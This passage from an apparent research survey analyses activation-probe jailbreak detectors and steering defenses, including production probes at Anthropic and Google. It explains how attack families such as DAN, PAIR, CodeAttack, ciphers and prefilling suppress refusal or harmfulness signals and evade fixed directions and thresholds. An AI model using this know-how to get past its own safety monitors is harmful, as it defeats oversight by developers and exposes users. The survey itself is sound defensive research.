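Derya and Sunar describe the calibration, which takes 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks from one attack family. For the toxic concept, JBShield pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one and subtracts their last-token activations, which gives 30 difference vectors $d_i$. The direction is the unit vector along which these differences are largest overall:

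$$v_t = \arg\max_{\|v\| = 1} \sum_{i=1}^{30} (d_i \cdot v)^2$$

This is the top right-singular vector of the matrix with rows $d_i$. The jailbreak direction $v_j$ comes from the differences between jailbreaks and harmful prompts in the same way. Each concept has its own layer, $l_t$ or $l_j$, chosen where the two groups' activations have the lowest cosine similarity.

For a new prompt, JBShield subtracts a stored mean from the activation at each of the two layers and compares the result with the direction for that layer:

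$$s_t = \cos\!\left(h_{l_t} - \bar{h}^{\,\text{harmless}}_{l_t},\; v_t\right), \qquad s_j = \cos\!\left(h_{l_j} - \bar{h}^{\,\text{harmful}}_{l_j},\; v_j\right)$$

JBShield flags a prompt as a jailbreak only if its toxic score and jailbreak score both reach their thresholds. A plain harmful request should have a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score, so JBShield doesn't flag it and relies on the model to refuse. But an attack goes undetected if either score is below its threshold.

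JBShield's jailbreak layer and direction are specific to one attack family, so Derya and Sunar object that the method assumes the defender knows which family a prompt comes from. The defender could run a separate check for every known family, but each check would add false alarms, and none would be designed for a family that appeared after calibration.

### RTV and the shape of normal prompts

Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), Derya and Sunar's alternative, learns what harmless prompts and plain harmful requests normally look like and flags anything that resembles neither. It uses no jailbreaks in calibration.

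On Llama-3-8B, RTV computes a refusal direction at each of layers 18, 25 and 32 from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it measures the cosine similarity between these directions and the activations of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers (three layers times five tokens). Derya and Sunar call these numbers a fingerprint. For each group of prompts, RTV stores the mean fingerprint $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together.

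RTV then measures how far a new fingerprint $f$ is from each group by its Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f - \mu)}$$

This distance accounts for how the numbers normally vary together. If two of them have a correlation of 0.9, they are usually high or low together. A prompt with both numbers one standard deviation above average then has a distance of about 1.0. A prompt with one number a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below has a distance of about 4.5, although neither number is unusual alone. A jailbreak can therefore stand out if it changes the refusal signal more at one layer than at another.

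A prompt's final score is its distance to the nearer of the two groups. RTV flags prompts that score above the 95th percentile of the calibration prompts, which is intended to give a 5% false positive rate. Plain harmful requests usually pass because they are close to the harmful group, so RTV relies on the model to refuse them.

Knowledge of attacks still influenced RTV's design. Derya and Sunar developed it after studying how one attack's prompts behaved at layers 18 and 32, and it uses both of those layers plus a third. A defense can therefore contain information about known jailbreaks even if none appear in its calibration data.

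### MTK and stored neighbors

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) compares each new prompt with stored examples at every layer, without using an activation direction. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stored the last-token activations of 800 benign prompts and 800 plain harmful requests.

For each new prompt, MTK ranks all 1,600 examples at each layer by their distance from the prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign examples. The average is 5.5 if those ten are also the nearest examples overall, and 44.5 if exactly 39 harmful examples are nearer than all ten.

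A model with 32 layers gives each prompt a sequence of 32 such averages. Zhang and colleagues expected benign prompts to stay near benign examples throughout. They expected jailbreaks, which contain a harmful request, to be near harmful examples at some layers and move toward benign ones as the disguise takes effect. In their example, AutoDAN prompts were closest to harmful requests at around layers 16 to 20 and moved toward the benign examples after about layer 22.

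The final decision comes from an isolation forest, which splits data at random and gives a high score to any point it can separate from the rest in a few splits. The team trained it only on the sequences of benign prompts and set the threshold at a quantile of their scores.

A quarter of the stored benign examples are harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to make a bomb-shaped cake. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary benign prompts, MTK flagged only 2% of questions like these and caught 95% of jailbreaks. Adding such questions to other detectors' training data reduced their false alarms, but often made them catch fewer jailbreaks. For one detector, the share caught fell from 73% to 41%.

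MTK keeps only the order of the examples, not the distances, so stretching all distances equally doesn't affect it. MTK still depends on which examples the engineer stored.

### SALO and activations throughout the prompt

Most of the detectors so far read activations at the end of the prompt. Hu and colleagues looked for better places to read them using causal tracing, an experiment that copies activations from one run of a model into another. For pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", they copied activations from the first into the second. If the model then refused to explain how to make a cake, the copied activations were enough to cause a refusal.

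Across 40 pairs, copying had the strongest effect in the middle layers just after the harmful word. The effect then weakened, but partly recovered at the last token. On Llama-3.2-3B, copying three layers at the token after the harmful word produced, at best, a refusal in more than 60% of cases, compared with about 30% at the last token.

An attack that adds a suffix can change the activation at the last token but not those at the harmful words before it, because each activation depends only on the tokens up to its position. A role-play introduction can change the activations at the harmful words because it comes before the request, and a translation replaces the request itself. Hu and colleagues also warn that a cipher may leave no signal if the model doesn't recognize the harmful meaning.

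The Sparse Activation Localization Operator (SALO) is a detector that takes the activations of all prompt tokens in a window of middle layers, such as layers 5 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. It slides small filters over these activations, each covering three layers and two, three or five tokens, as an image classifier slides filters over a picture. SALO keeps only the strongest response of each filter, because the signal is brief and averaging over a long prompt would dilute it. A final linear layer turns these responses into a score.

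SALO's training set contained about 5,500 harmful and benign prompts, with jailbreaks removed. Its threshold flags 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest. That rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but few ordinary prompts sound as suspicious as those in XSTest.

### TrajGuard and activations during the reply

A disguised request may become recognizable as harmful only once the model starts to answer it. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the activations of jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those of benign prompts at the end of the input, then moved toward those of harmful requests as the model wrote its reply. The shift was almost immediate on Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B.

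TrajGuard stores the mean and covariance of the activations of 8,000 benign and 10,000 harmful instructions at eight layers. For each new token of the reply, it computes a risk score at every layer:

$$r_{l,t} = d^{\,\text{benign}}_{l,t} - d^{\,\text{harmful}}_{l,t}$$

Both terms are Mahalanobis distances, so the score rises as the reply moves away from the benign group and toward the harmful one. TrajGuard averages the scores over eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then averages the results across the layers. It also blends each new result with earlier ones to smooth noise. If the final score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses generation and a judge model reads the prompt and the partial reply. The judge either stops the reply or lets it continue, in which case TrajGuard resets the score.

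In the main tests, Liu and colleagues used the host model as its own judge. TrajGuard called the judge about six times per 100 ordinary instructions and 47 times per 100 XSTest prompts. It needs the judge to avoid refusing many harmless prompts. On Vicuna-7B, the activation scores alone raised the share of harmless prompts refused by 18.4 percentage points, while the full system raised it by 1.0.

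The model also writes part of a harmful answer before TrajGuard has enough evidence to stop it. TrajGuard stopped most attacks after an average of 18 to 33 tokens, but needed about 86 for DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fictional scenes. Computing the stored means doesn't require jailbreak examples, but Liu and colleagues chose the eight layers by measuring where jailbreak activations were most distinctive.

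### Defenses that change activations

Some defenses change the model's behavior instead of flagging attacks. The best-known early example is circuit breakers, a 2024 method that retrains the model's weights to redirect activations that would lead to harmful output. Derya and Sunar note that later researchers broke both released models with a 100% success rate by altering the vectors that represent the input tokens, which a user who can only type text can't do.

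JBShield has a second component that changes activations while the model runs. When it detects the toxic concept, it adds a multiple of the toxic direction to the activation to strengthen the signs of harm. When it detects the jailbreak concept, it subtracts a multiple of the jailbreak direction. In tests on five models, leaving out the addition raised the average attack success rate to 12%, and leaving out the subtraction raised it to 13%.

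SafeInt learns what change to make. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SafeInt*, replace the last token's activation $h$ at layer 12 with

$$\tilde{h} = h + U^\top (W h + b - U h)$$

The rows of $U$ define a few directions, and $Uh$ gives the activation's current coordinates along them. The formula replaces these with new coordinates, $Wh + b$, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In the toy model, suppose $U$ contains only the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the new coordinate for the disguised attack at (2, 1) is 6.0. The old coordinate is 2.0, so SafeInt adds 4.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and moves the activation to (4.4, 4.2), well onto the harmful side.

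Wu and colleagues trained $U$, $W$ and $b$ on GCG jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless prompts. The training objective favors changes that make later layers represent a jailbreak like a plain harmful request, which the model already refuses. It penalizes changes to the activations of plain harmful requests and harmless prompts. SafeInt therefore needs no threshold and applies the same formula to every prompt.

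On Vicuna-7B, SafeInt reduced GCG's success rate from 90% to 0% on 50 held-out requests. GCG was the attack in SafeInt's training data, so this result doesn't show whether the learned change works on other attack families, which Wu and colleagues tested separately.

### Probes in production

Large AI companies use probes mainly because they add little computation. The host model already computes the activations that a probe reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

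#### Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a system to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe joins the activations from all layers into one vector and scores every token of the conversation, including the reply.

Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening, but only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the opening toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get $\bar{z}_t$, and weight the loss at each token by

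$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t / \tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'} / \tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Tokens with low scores barely count, so the opening of a harmful conversation can score low with little penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily.

In the full system, the probe monitors all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a separate classifier based on a smaller Claude model. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The team ran the system in the background on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Combining the probe and the classifier helps because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

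People hired to break the system spent about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. No attack got the system to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that a new system can resist determined attackers, but it doesn't measure how well an unchanged probe would work a year later. The training data seem to include some known attack styles, since Cunningham and colleagues mention ciphers that their classifiers learn to block.

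#### Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google was running probes in user-facing versions of Gemini by January 2026. The paper's experiments covered requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these probes read only the input.

Long inputs were a particular problem for probes that average over tokens. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 9,950 tokens in a document score −1 each. The average is about −0.9, which looks harmless, but the maximum is 10. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest score of any token, or of any short run of tokens. These probes worked better on long inputs even though the training data contained only short ones.

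They also combined a probe with a language model, using the language model only when the probe's score fell between two thresholds. The combination had a lower error rate than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The training data included direct requests for attacks but no jailbreaks, which the team kept for testing. Their methods did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

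### What each design fixes in advance

A threshold is much easier to replace than a direction or probe. An engineer can set a new threshold with a fresh sample of benign prompts, but a new direction or probe has to be fitted and tested again. All the designs also depend on the host model, because retraining it can change the activations the defense reads. Circuit breakers are missing from the table because they have no parts separate from the model's weights.

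| Design | Direction or learned pattern | Layers | Tokens | Reference set | Threshold | Host model in tests | Needs known jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | Difference of means | Usually one | Often the last | Harmful and harmless prompts | One | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | No |
| Linear probe | Trained weights | One or more | One or more | Labeled prompts | One | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and others | Optional |
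| AlignTree | Refusal direction, nonlinear classifiers and random forest | All for the direction, a selection for the classifiers | First three and last five | Harmful, harmless and jailbreak prompts | One | Nine open models | **Yes** |
| JBShield | Toxic and jailbreak directions | One per concept | Last | 30 harmless, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts | Two | Five open models | **Yes**, for each family |
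| RTV | Three refusal directions, two means and covariances | 18, 25 and 32 | Last five | 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts | One | Llama-3-8B | No, but an attack informed the design |
| MTK | Isolation forest | All | Last | 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts | One | Four open models | No |
| SALO | Trained filters | Window in the middle | All in the prompt | About 5,500 prompts | One | Three open models | No |
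| TrajGuard | Benign and harmful means and covariances | Eight | All in the reply | 8,000 benign and 10,000 harmful prompts | One, then a judge | Four open models | **Yes**, to choose layers |
| SafeInt | Learned change to activations | 12 | Last | GCG, harmful and harmless prompts | None | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B | **Yes** |
| Anthropic's probe | Trained weights | All | All in the conversation | Synthetic conversations | One to pass on, one to refuse | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apparently some |
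| Google's probes | Trained weights | One in the middle | All in the prompt | Cyberattack requests and benign prompts | One, or two with a language model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No |

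## Why a fixed direction can stop working

A new attack family can get past a detector if its scores fall close to the threshold, even if it doesn't look like ordinary traffic.

### A small shift with a large effect

Suppose a detector scores prompts along a fixed direction, and benign prompts' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a 1% false positive rate. Jailbreaks from a family the engineer knew about have a mean score of 4, while those from a new family have the same spread but a mean of only 2.4.

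For a family with mean $\mu$ and a threshold $T$:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \Phi(\mu - T), \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because AUROC depends on the difference between two random scores, which varies more than either score alone.

| Attack family | Mean score | Detection rate at 1% FPR | AUROC |
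|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known | 4.0 | 95% | 0.998 |
| New | 2.4 | 53% | 0.955 |

The share of missed attacks rises from 5% to 47%, while AUROC drops by only about 0.04. The new attacks' mean score is almost at the threshold, so nearly half of them fall below it. AUROC changes little because most of the new attacks still score higher than most benign prompts. An engineer who tracked only AUROC might therefore miss the rise in missed attacks.

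A new threshold wouldn't solve the problem. To catch 95% of the new family, the engineer would have to lower it to 0.73, and the detector would then flag 23% of benign prompts.

Some probes fail because they learned surface wording from the start. Other failures have five main causes. An attack can move activations along other directions, suppress refusal without hiding harmfulness, encode or translate the request, or place the harmful content after the position the detector reads. The host model can also change.

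All of these causes can arise even when the attacker doesn't know about the defense, because a technique that gets a model to comply may lower a detector's scores as a side effect. Attackers can also design jailbreaks to evade a particular defense, and the defense's detection rate on other attacks is a poor predictor of how well it will resist these.

### Activations that move along other directions

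Suppose the new family is as far from the benign prompts as the old one, 4 units away, but at an angle of 53 degrees to the detector's direction. Its mean score is then 4 × cos 53° = 2.4, as in the example. If benign prompts vary equally in every direction, a detector fitted to the new family would still catch 95% of it, because only the direction of the attacks has changed, not their distance from the benign prompts.

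If the detector uses cosine similarity, movement at right angles to its direction can lower the scores as well.

Real jailbreaks also seem to do more than move a prompt's activations from the harmful side to the harmless side. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared the last-token activations of 32,507 benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts on Vicuna-7B. The jailbreaks came from seven attack methods and mostly formed regions of their own. At every layer, fewer than 40% of them fell within the region of plain harmful requests.

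Earlier researchers had reached different conclusions from much smaller samples. When Gao and colleagues repeated one analysis with 60 prompts of each type, jailbreaks appeared to be mixed in with the benign prompts, but with 500 of each type, the jailbreaks separated from both benign and harmful prompts.

The team also moved the activations of harmful prompts in random directions, and the model refused fewer of them as the distance grew. This suggests that an attack can disable refusal without making a request look harmless, although a large random change may also disrupt the model in other ways.

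Gao and colleagues also concluded that no straight boundary separates harmful from benign prompts in most layers. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from low-dimensional maps of the activations. Groups that overlap on such a map can be easy to separate in the full space, where Llorente-Saguer fitted single directions that easily separated harmful from benign prompts.

How far added text moves a prompt's activations also depends on where the attacker puts it. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues) measured this shift for harmful prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, using cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) averaged over all layers. Prompts with an added prefix were 0.09 from the original harmful prompt and 0.22 from a matching benign one. Prompts with an added suffix were far from both, at 0.47 and 0.67. Part of the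 suffix's effect may come from the measurement, since a suffix changes which token comes last.

The same team trained a probe at every layer, but none reliably caught all the rewordings they tried. On Qwen3-4B, for example, probes at early layers detected a prefix that framed the request as fiction, but those at the last layers mostly missed it. These probes had learned to tell descriptions of explicit images from descriptions of home scenes, so a general jailbreak detector may be weak at different layers.

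### Suppressed refusal and remaining harmfulness

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal, and *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reproduces the effect of removing it. Refusals fell from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

However, a direction that controls refusal doesn't necessarily measure harmfulness. Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's message, and Zhao and colleagues compared the model's representations at the last token of the message and the last token of the template. At the end of the message, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the template, harmful requests that the model would answer clustered with harmless ones. A detector that reads the last token of the template may therefore measure whether the model is about to refuse, which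 is what a successful jailbreak changes.

On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction makes a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to show that their effects differ. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is strong evidence that the directions have separate effects, because the experiment changed the activations rather than only finding a correlation.

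Zhao and colleagues built a detector to read harmfulness. On Qwen2, it classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that reads the text.

The harmfulness signal can also survive prefilling, an attack in which the user writes the opening words of the model's reply. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a monitor that read this signal on Qwen2.5-1.5B caught every harmful prompt under the attack without a false alarm. However, adding the same direction to the model's activations to restore refusal worked badly. At the best settings, the model refused 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but also 40% to 50% of benign ones.

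Other attacks do suppress the harmfulness signal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for successful jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, using directions calculated from plain harmful and harmless prompts:

| Attack | Technique | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Role-play | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Refinement by an attacker model | Suppressed | Present |
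| CodeAttack | Request hidden in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

A harmfulness detector should catch DAN and miss PAIR, and a refusal detector should do the reverse. CodeAttack would probably get past both. How much a jailbreak reduces similarity to the harmfulness direction also depends on the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks greatly reduced this similarity on Vicuna-13B, but reduced it much less on MPT-7B.

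Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated in later layers. A detector at layer 12 may therefore measure a mixture of both, even if its designer meant to measure only one.

#### Whether refusal needs more than one direction

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than safety, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to other refusals.

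Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

So one direction may be enough to control safety refusals but not to recognize every kind of refusal. In the numerical example, if the detector's direction had a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that separates a new attack family, that family's mean score would fall from 4 to 2 and its detection rate to 37%. Joad and colleagues compared kinds of refusal, not attack families, so this calculation only illustrates how much such an angle could reduce detection.

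*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations vary along more dimensions for harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses than for harmful prompts it rightly refuses. A single refusal direction may therefore predict a detector's false alarms poorly. Harmfulness may not have a single direction either, since Zhao and colleagues found that its direction varied across risk categories.

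### Seven attacks on five models

The broadest comparison of attacks is in *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues. They trained probes to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the probes to successful jailbreaks from seven attack methods. From roughly the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B on, the probes were about 99% accurate on held-out plain prompts, but in the earlier layers they classified most jailbreaks as harmless.

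The attacks differed in later layers. PAIR and AutoDAN looked harmful by the final layers, so a late-layer detector could catch them. DeepInception, CodeChameleon and ReNeLLM looked safe at every layer, so moving the same kind of probe to a different layer would not have helped detect them. CodeChameleon encrypts the request, and ReNeLLM rewrites it and embeds it in another task.

He and colleagues also looked for the attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention step, that contribute most to refusal. The table shows the activity of the main refusal head in each model, on a scale where plain harmful requests average 1:

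| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
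| DeepInception | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

He et al. conclude that every attack suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens a separate signal for agreement, but their measurements include exceptions. On Llama-2-7B, GCG and PAIR raised the agreement head from −0.02 to 0.98 but left the refusal head as active as it was for plain harmful requests. A detector that looks only for missing refusal could overlook such attacks.

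The same attack can also affect models very differently. ReNeLLM almost completely suppressed the refusal head in Llama-2-13B but left it fully active in Vicuna-7B. A defense's success against an attack on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, even a closely related one.

Activity in these heads is related to a detector's score, though not identical to it. Across the five models, changes in the refusal and agreement heads correlated at 0.64 to 0.79 with how safe a jailbreak was according to the probes.

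### Encoded and translated requests

A cipher can leave no sign of harm in the prompt if the model decodes it only while writing the reply. This could explain why CodeChameleon looked safe at every layer on Llama-2-7B and why CodeAttack prompts were close to benign ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

Such attacks can be much harder to detect than the new family in the numerical example. If their mean score is 0, the same as for benign prompts, the detector catches 1% of them and its AUROC is 0.5, so no threshold can separate them from benign prompts.

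DeepInception's nested fictional scenes also looked safe at every layer, so attacks can produce this result without encoding. Translation may not work like a cipher, because a model can understand many languages without decoding them step by step. Neither *HARC* nor *JailbreakScope* tested translated jailbreaks. A translated request might keep its harmfulness signal in a language the model understands well but lose it in one the model barely understands.

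### Harmful content after the position that the detector reads

Some conversations become harmful only after the detector has produced its score, in a later message or in the reply itself.

Chua and colleagues calculated new harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. DAN and PAIR had each suppressed one signal in the prompt, but replies to them looked like ordinary harmful replies on both signals. Replies to CodeAttack were weaker on both but distinct from benign replies. The researchers plotted each attack at the token where its signals were strongest, so a detector that reads a fixed position would probably find smaller differences.

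A single reading early in the reply can also be misleading. He et al. describe an AutoDAN attack in which Llama-2-7B began by refusing and then answered anyway. The refusal head was active at first but became less active before the harmful part. A defense that checked only the first reply token would have recorded a normal refusal.

Response-time probing addresses this problem by reading activations from the first few tokens the model generates. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed it as a defense against prefilling and tested an explanation of why defenses that read only the prompt might fail. The explanation concerned AlphaSteer, which corrects the part of an activation outside the space used by benign prompts. If prefilling moved an activation into that space, AlphaSteer would have almost nothing to correct.

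Mitra checked this by measuring the part outside the benign space with and without the prefilled words. But in November 2026, Mitra reported errors in the evaluation code and withdrew support for all the empirical results, including the claimed weakness to prefilling and the claimed success of the new probe. The experiment is therefore no evidence for or against the explanation.

Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those results. It is that a defense can't detect an attack by comparing activations with a benign reference at one layer if the attack's activation lies inside that reference. Checking again at each new token doesn't help as long as the activation stays inside it. The argument is sound but nearly true by definition. It doesn't establish which attacks produce such activations, or whether a defense could detect them at another layer or a later token.

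### Updates to the host model

A detector can also get worse because the host model has changed, even if the attacks haven't. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three models during fine-tuning and found that it rotated in all of them, most sharply at the start. Chua and colleagues had to keep recalculating their directions for the same reason while fine-tuning their own models.

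How much a fixed probe degrades after a model update depends very much on the type of update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models and tested them unchanged on updated versions. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning through small added weight matrices did so in 43% of cases, and the same kind of fine-tuning on a quantized model did so in 54%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports clear losses for standard probes after models were fine-tuned on refusals, but no comparable loss from quantization alone.

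For probes that detect harmful prompts, AUROC fell by a median of 0.024 across all of Duan's updates, while the detection rate at 1% FPR fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. The models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but along a different direction.

An update can make the old threshold unusable even when AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the probe and threshold fixed across 16 updates between publicly released models. In the update from base to instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. In the numerical example, adding 1.3 to every score would have the same effect on false positives and leave AUROC unchanged.

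The opposite happened between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. The detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Subtracting 1 from every score in the example gives nearly the same result, lowering the detection rate for a family from 74% to 36%. An engineer who watched only for more false positives would have thought the detector had improved.

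The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in a group made up mostly of updates that turned a base model into a chat model. In nine tests of later updates and training steps, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in prompt format and in which tokens Shire and Kim averaged, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

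In the second group, changes in the mean and spread of benign scores accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons. Changes in ordinary traffic can shift benign scores too, but Shire and Kim used the same prompts before and after each update, so the model or its prompt format must have caused these shifts. Researchers who test 2023 attacks on a 2023 model and 2026 attacks on a 2026 model could therefore mistake the effect of an update for a change in the attacks.

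## Detection of attack families left out of training

Researchers can test a detector on an unfamiliar attack family while keeping the host model fixed. They leave one family out of the detector's training data, then test the detector on that family. With ten families, they train ten detectors, each on nine families, and test each on the one left out. A detector that does as well on the missing family as on the familiar ones must rely on something the families share.

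Holding out an attack family imitates the arrival of a new attack but ignores dates, so the training data may include attacks newer than those in the test. The training data may also include close relatives of the held-out family. Among the twelve families that Tehabsim and colleagues use, PAIR and TAP both refine prompts with an attacker model, so leaving out PAIR alone would keep a similar attack in the training data. Three other families use persuasion and differ in which language model wrote the prompts. Random cross-validation creates the same problem in malware detection, because it keeps relatives of the test programs in the training set. Researchers also define families differently. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) holds out each of ten attack sources in turn, and one of them is plain harmful requests.

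Leaving out a large family also shrinks the training set. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports this problem for a classifier that takes text as input instead of activations. Character role-play was the most common type of jailbreak, so holding it out left the least training data. Even so, the results suggested that the classifier was less likely to detect a jailbreak the more its strategy differed from the others.

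### Opposite findings in 2024

In 2024, two teams asked whether different jailbreaks work through the same mechanism inside the model, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they calculated a jailbreak vector, the average difference between a model's activations on the jailbreak and on the plain version of the same request, measured at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer. They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it answered previously successful examples of every jailbreak type.

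The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. The vector from GCG, whose suffixes are near-gibberish, stopped every jailbreak in the test sets of the three models on which GCG worked well. Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they shared a sizable component.

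This is good evidence that one change to the activations can block many kinds of jailbreak. It is weaker evidence about detection, because a vector that made the model refuse everything would do just as well in this test. The shared component may do little more than make the model more likely to comply.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes used the last token's activation, averaged over all layers. When the training and test data included the same attack methods, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

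The team then held out the ten most successful attacks from training, one at a time. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70% and often fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, on which every type of probe transferred better.

Kirch and colleagues note that the Mistral model had no safety fine-tuning. Its probes also had many more successful attacks to learn from. The median attack on Mistral worked 26% of the time, and the best worked more than 90% of the time. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack worked only 14% of the time, or on about 42 of the 300 requests. Some of the poor transfer on other models may therefore come from a shortage of successful attacks to train on.

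Both findings can be true because the teams measured different things. Suppose two attacks move a model's activations along the same direction, but by different amounts:

| Attack | Benign prompts | Failed attempts | Successful attempts | Model complies above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Subtracting 5 from every score stops both attacks, as Ball and colleagues found with real jailbreaks. A probe trained to predict whether attack A succeeds would put its boundary at 2, so it would predict that every attempt with attack B succeeds. If half of those attempts fail, the probe's accuracy on attack B would be 50%. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still separate both attacks from benign prompts perfectly.

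Kirch and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. The team used its probes to change activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests, and could make the models comply more or less often. So a probe can be useful for controlling a model even if the same kind of probe predicts poorly on a new attack. A detector has to distinguish unfamiliar jailbreaks from benign prompts, and neither team tested whether a probe can do that.

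### Probes trained on a single collection

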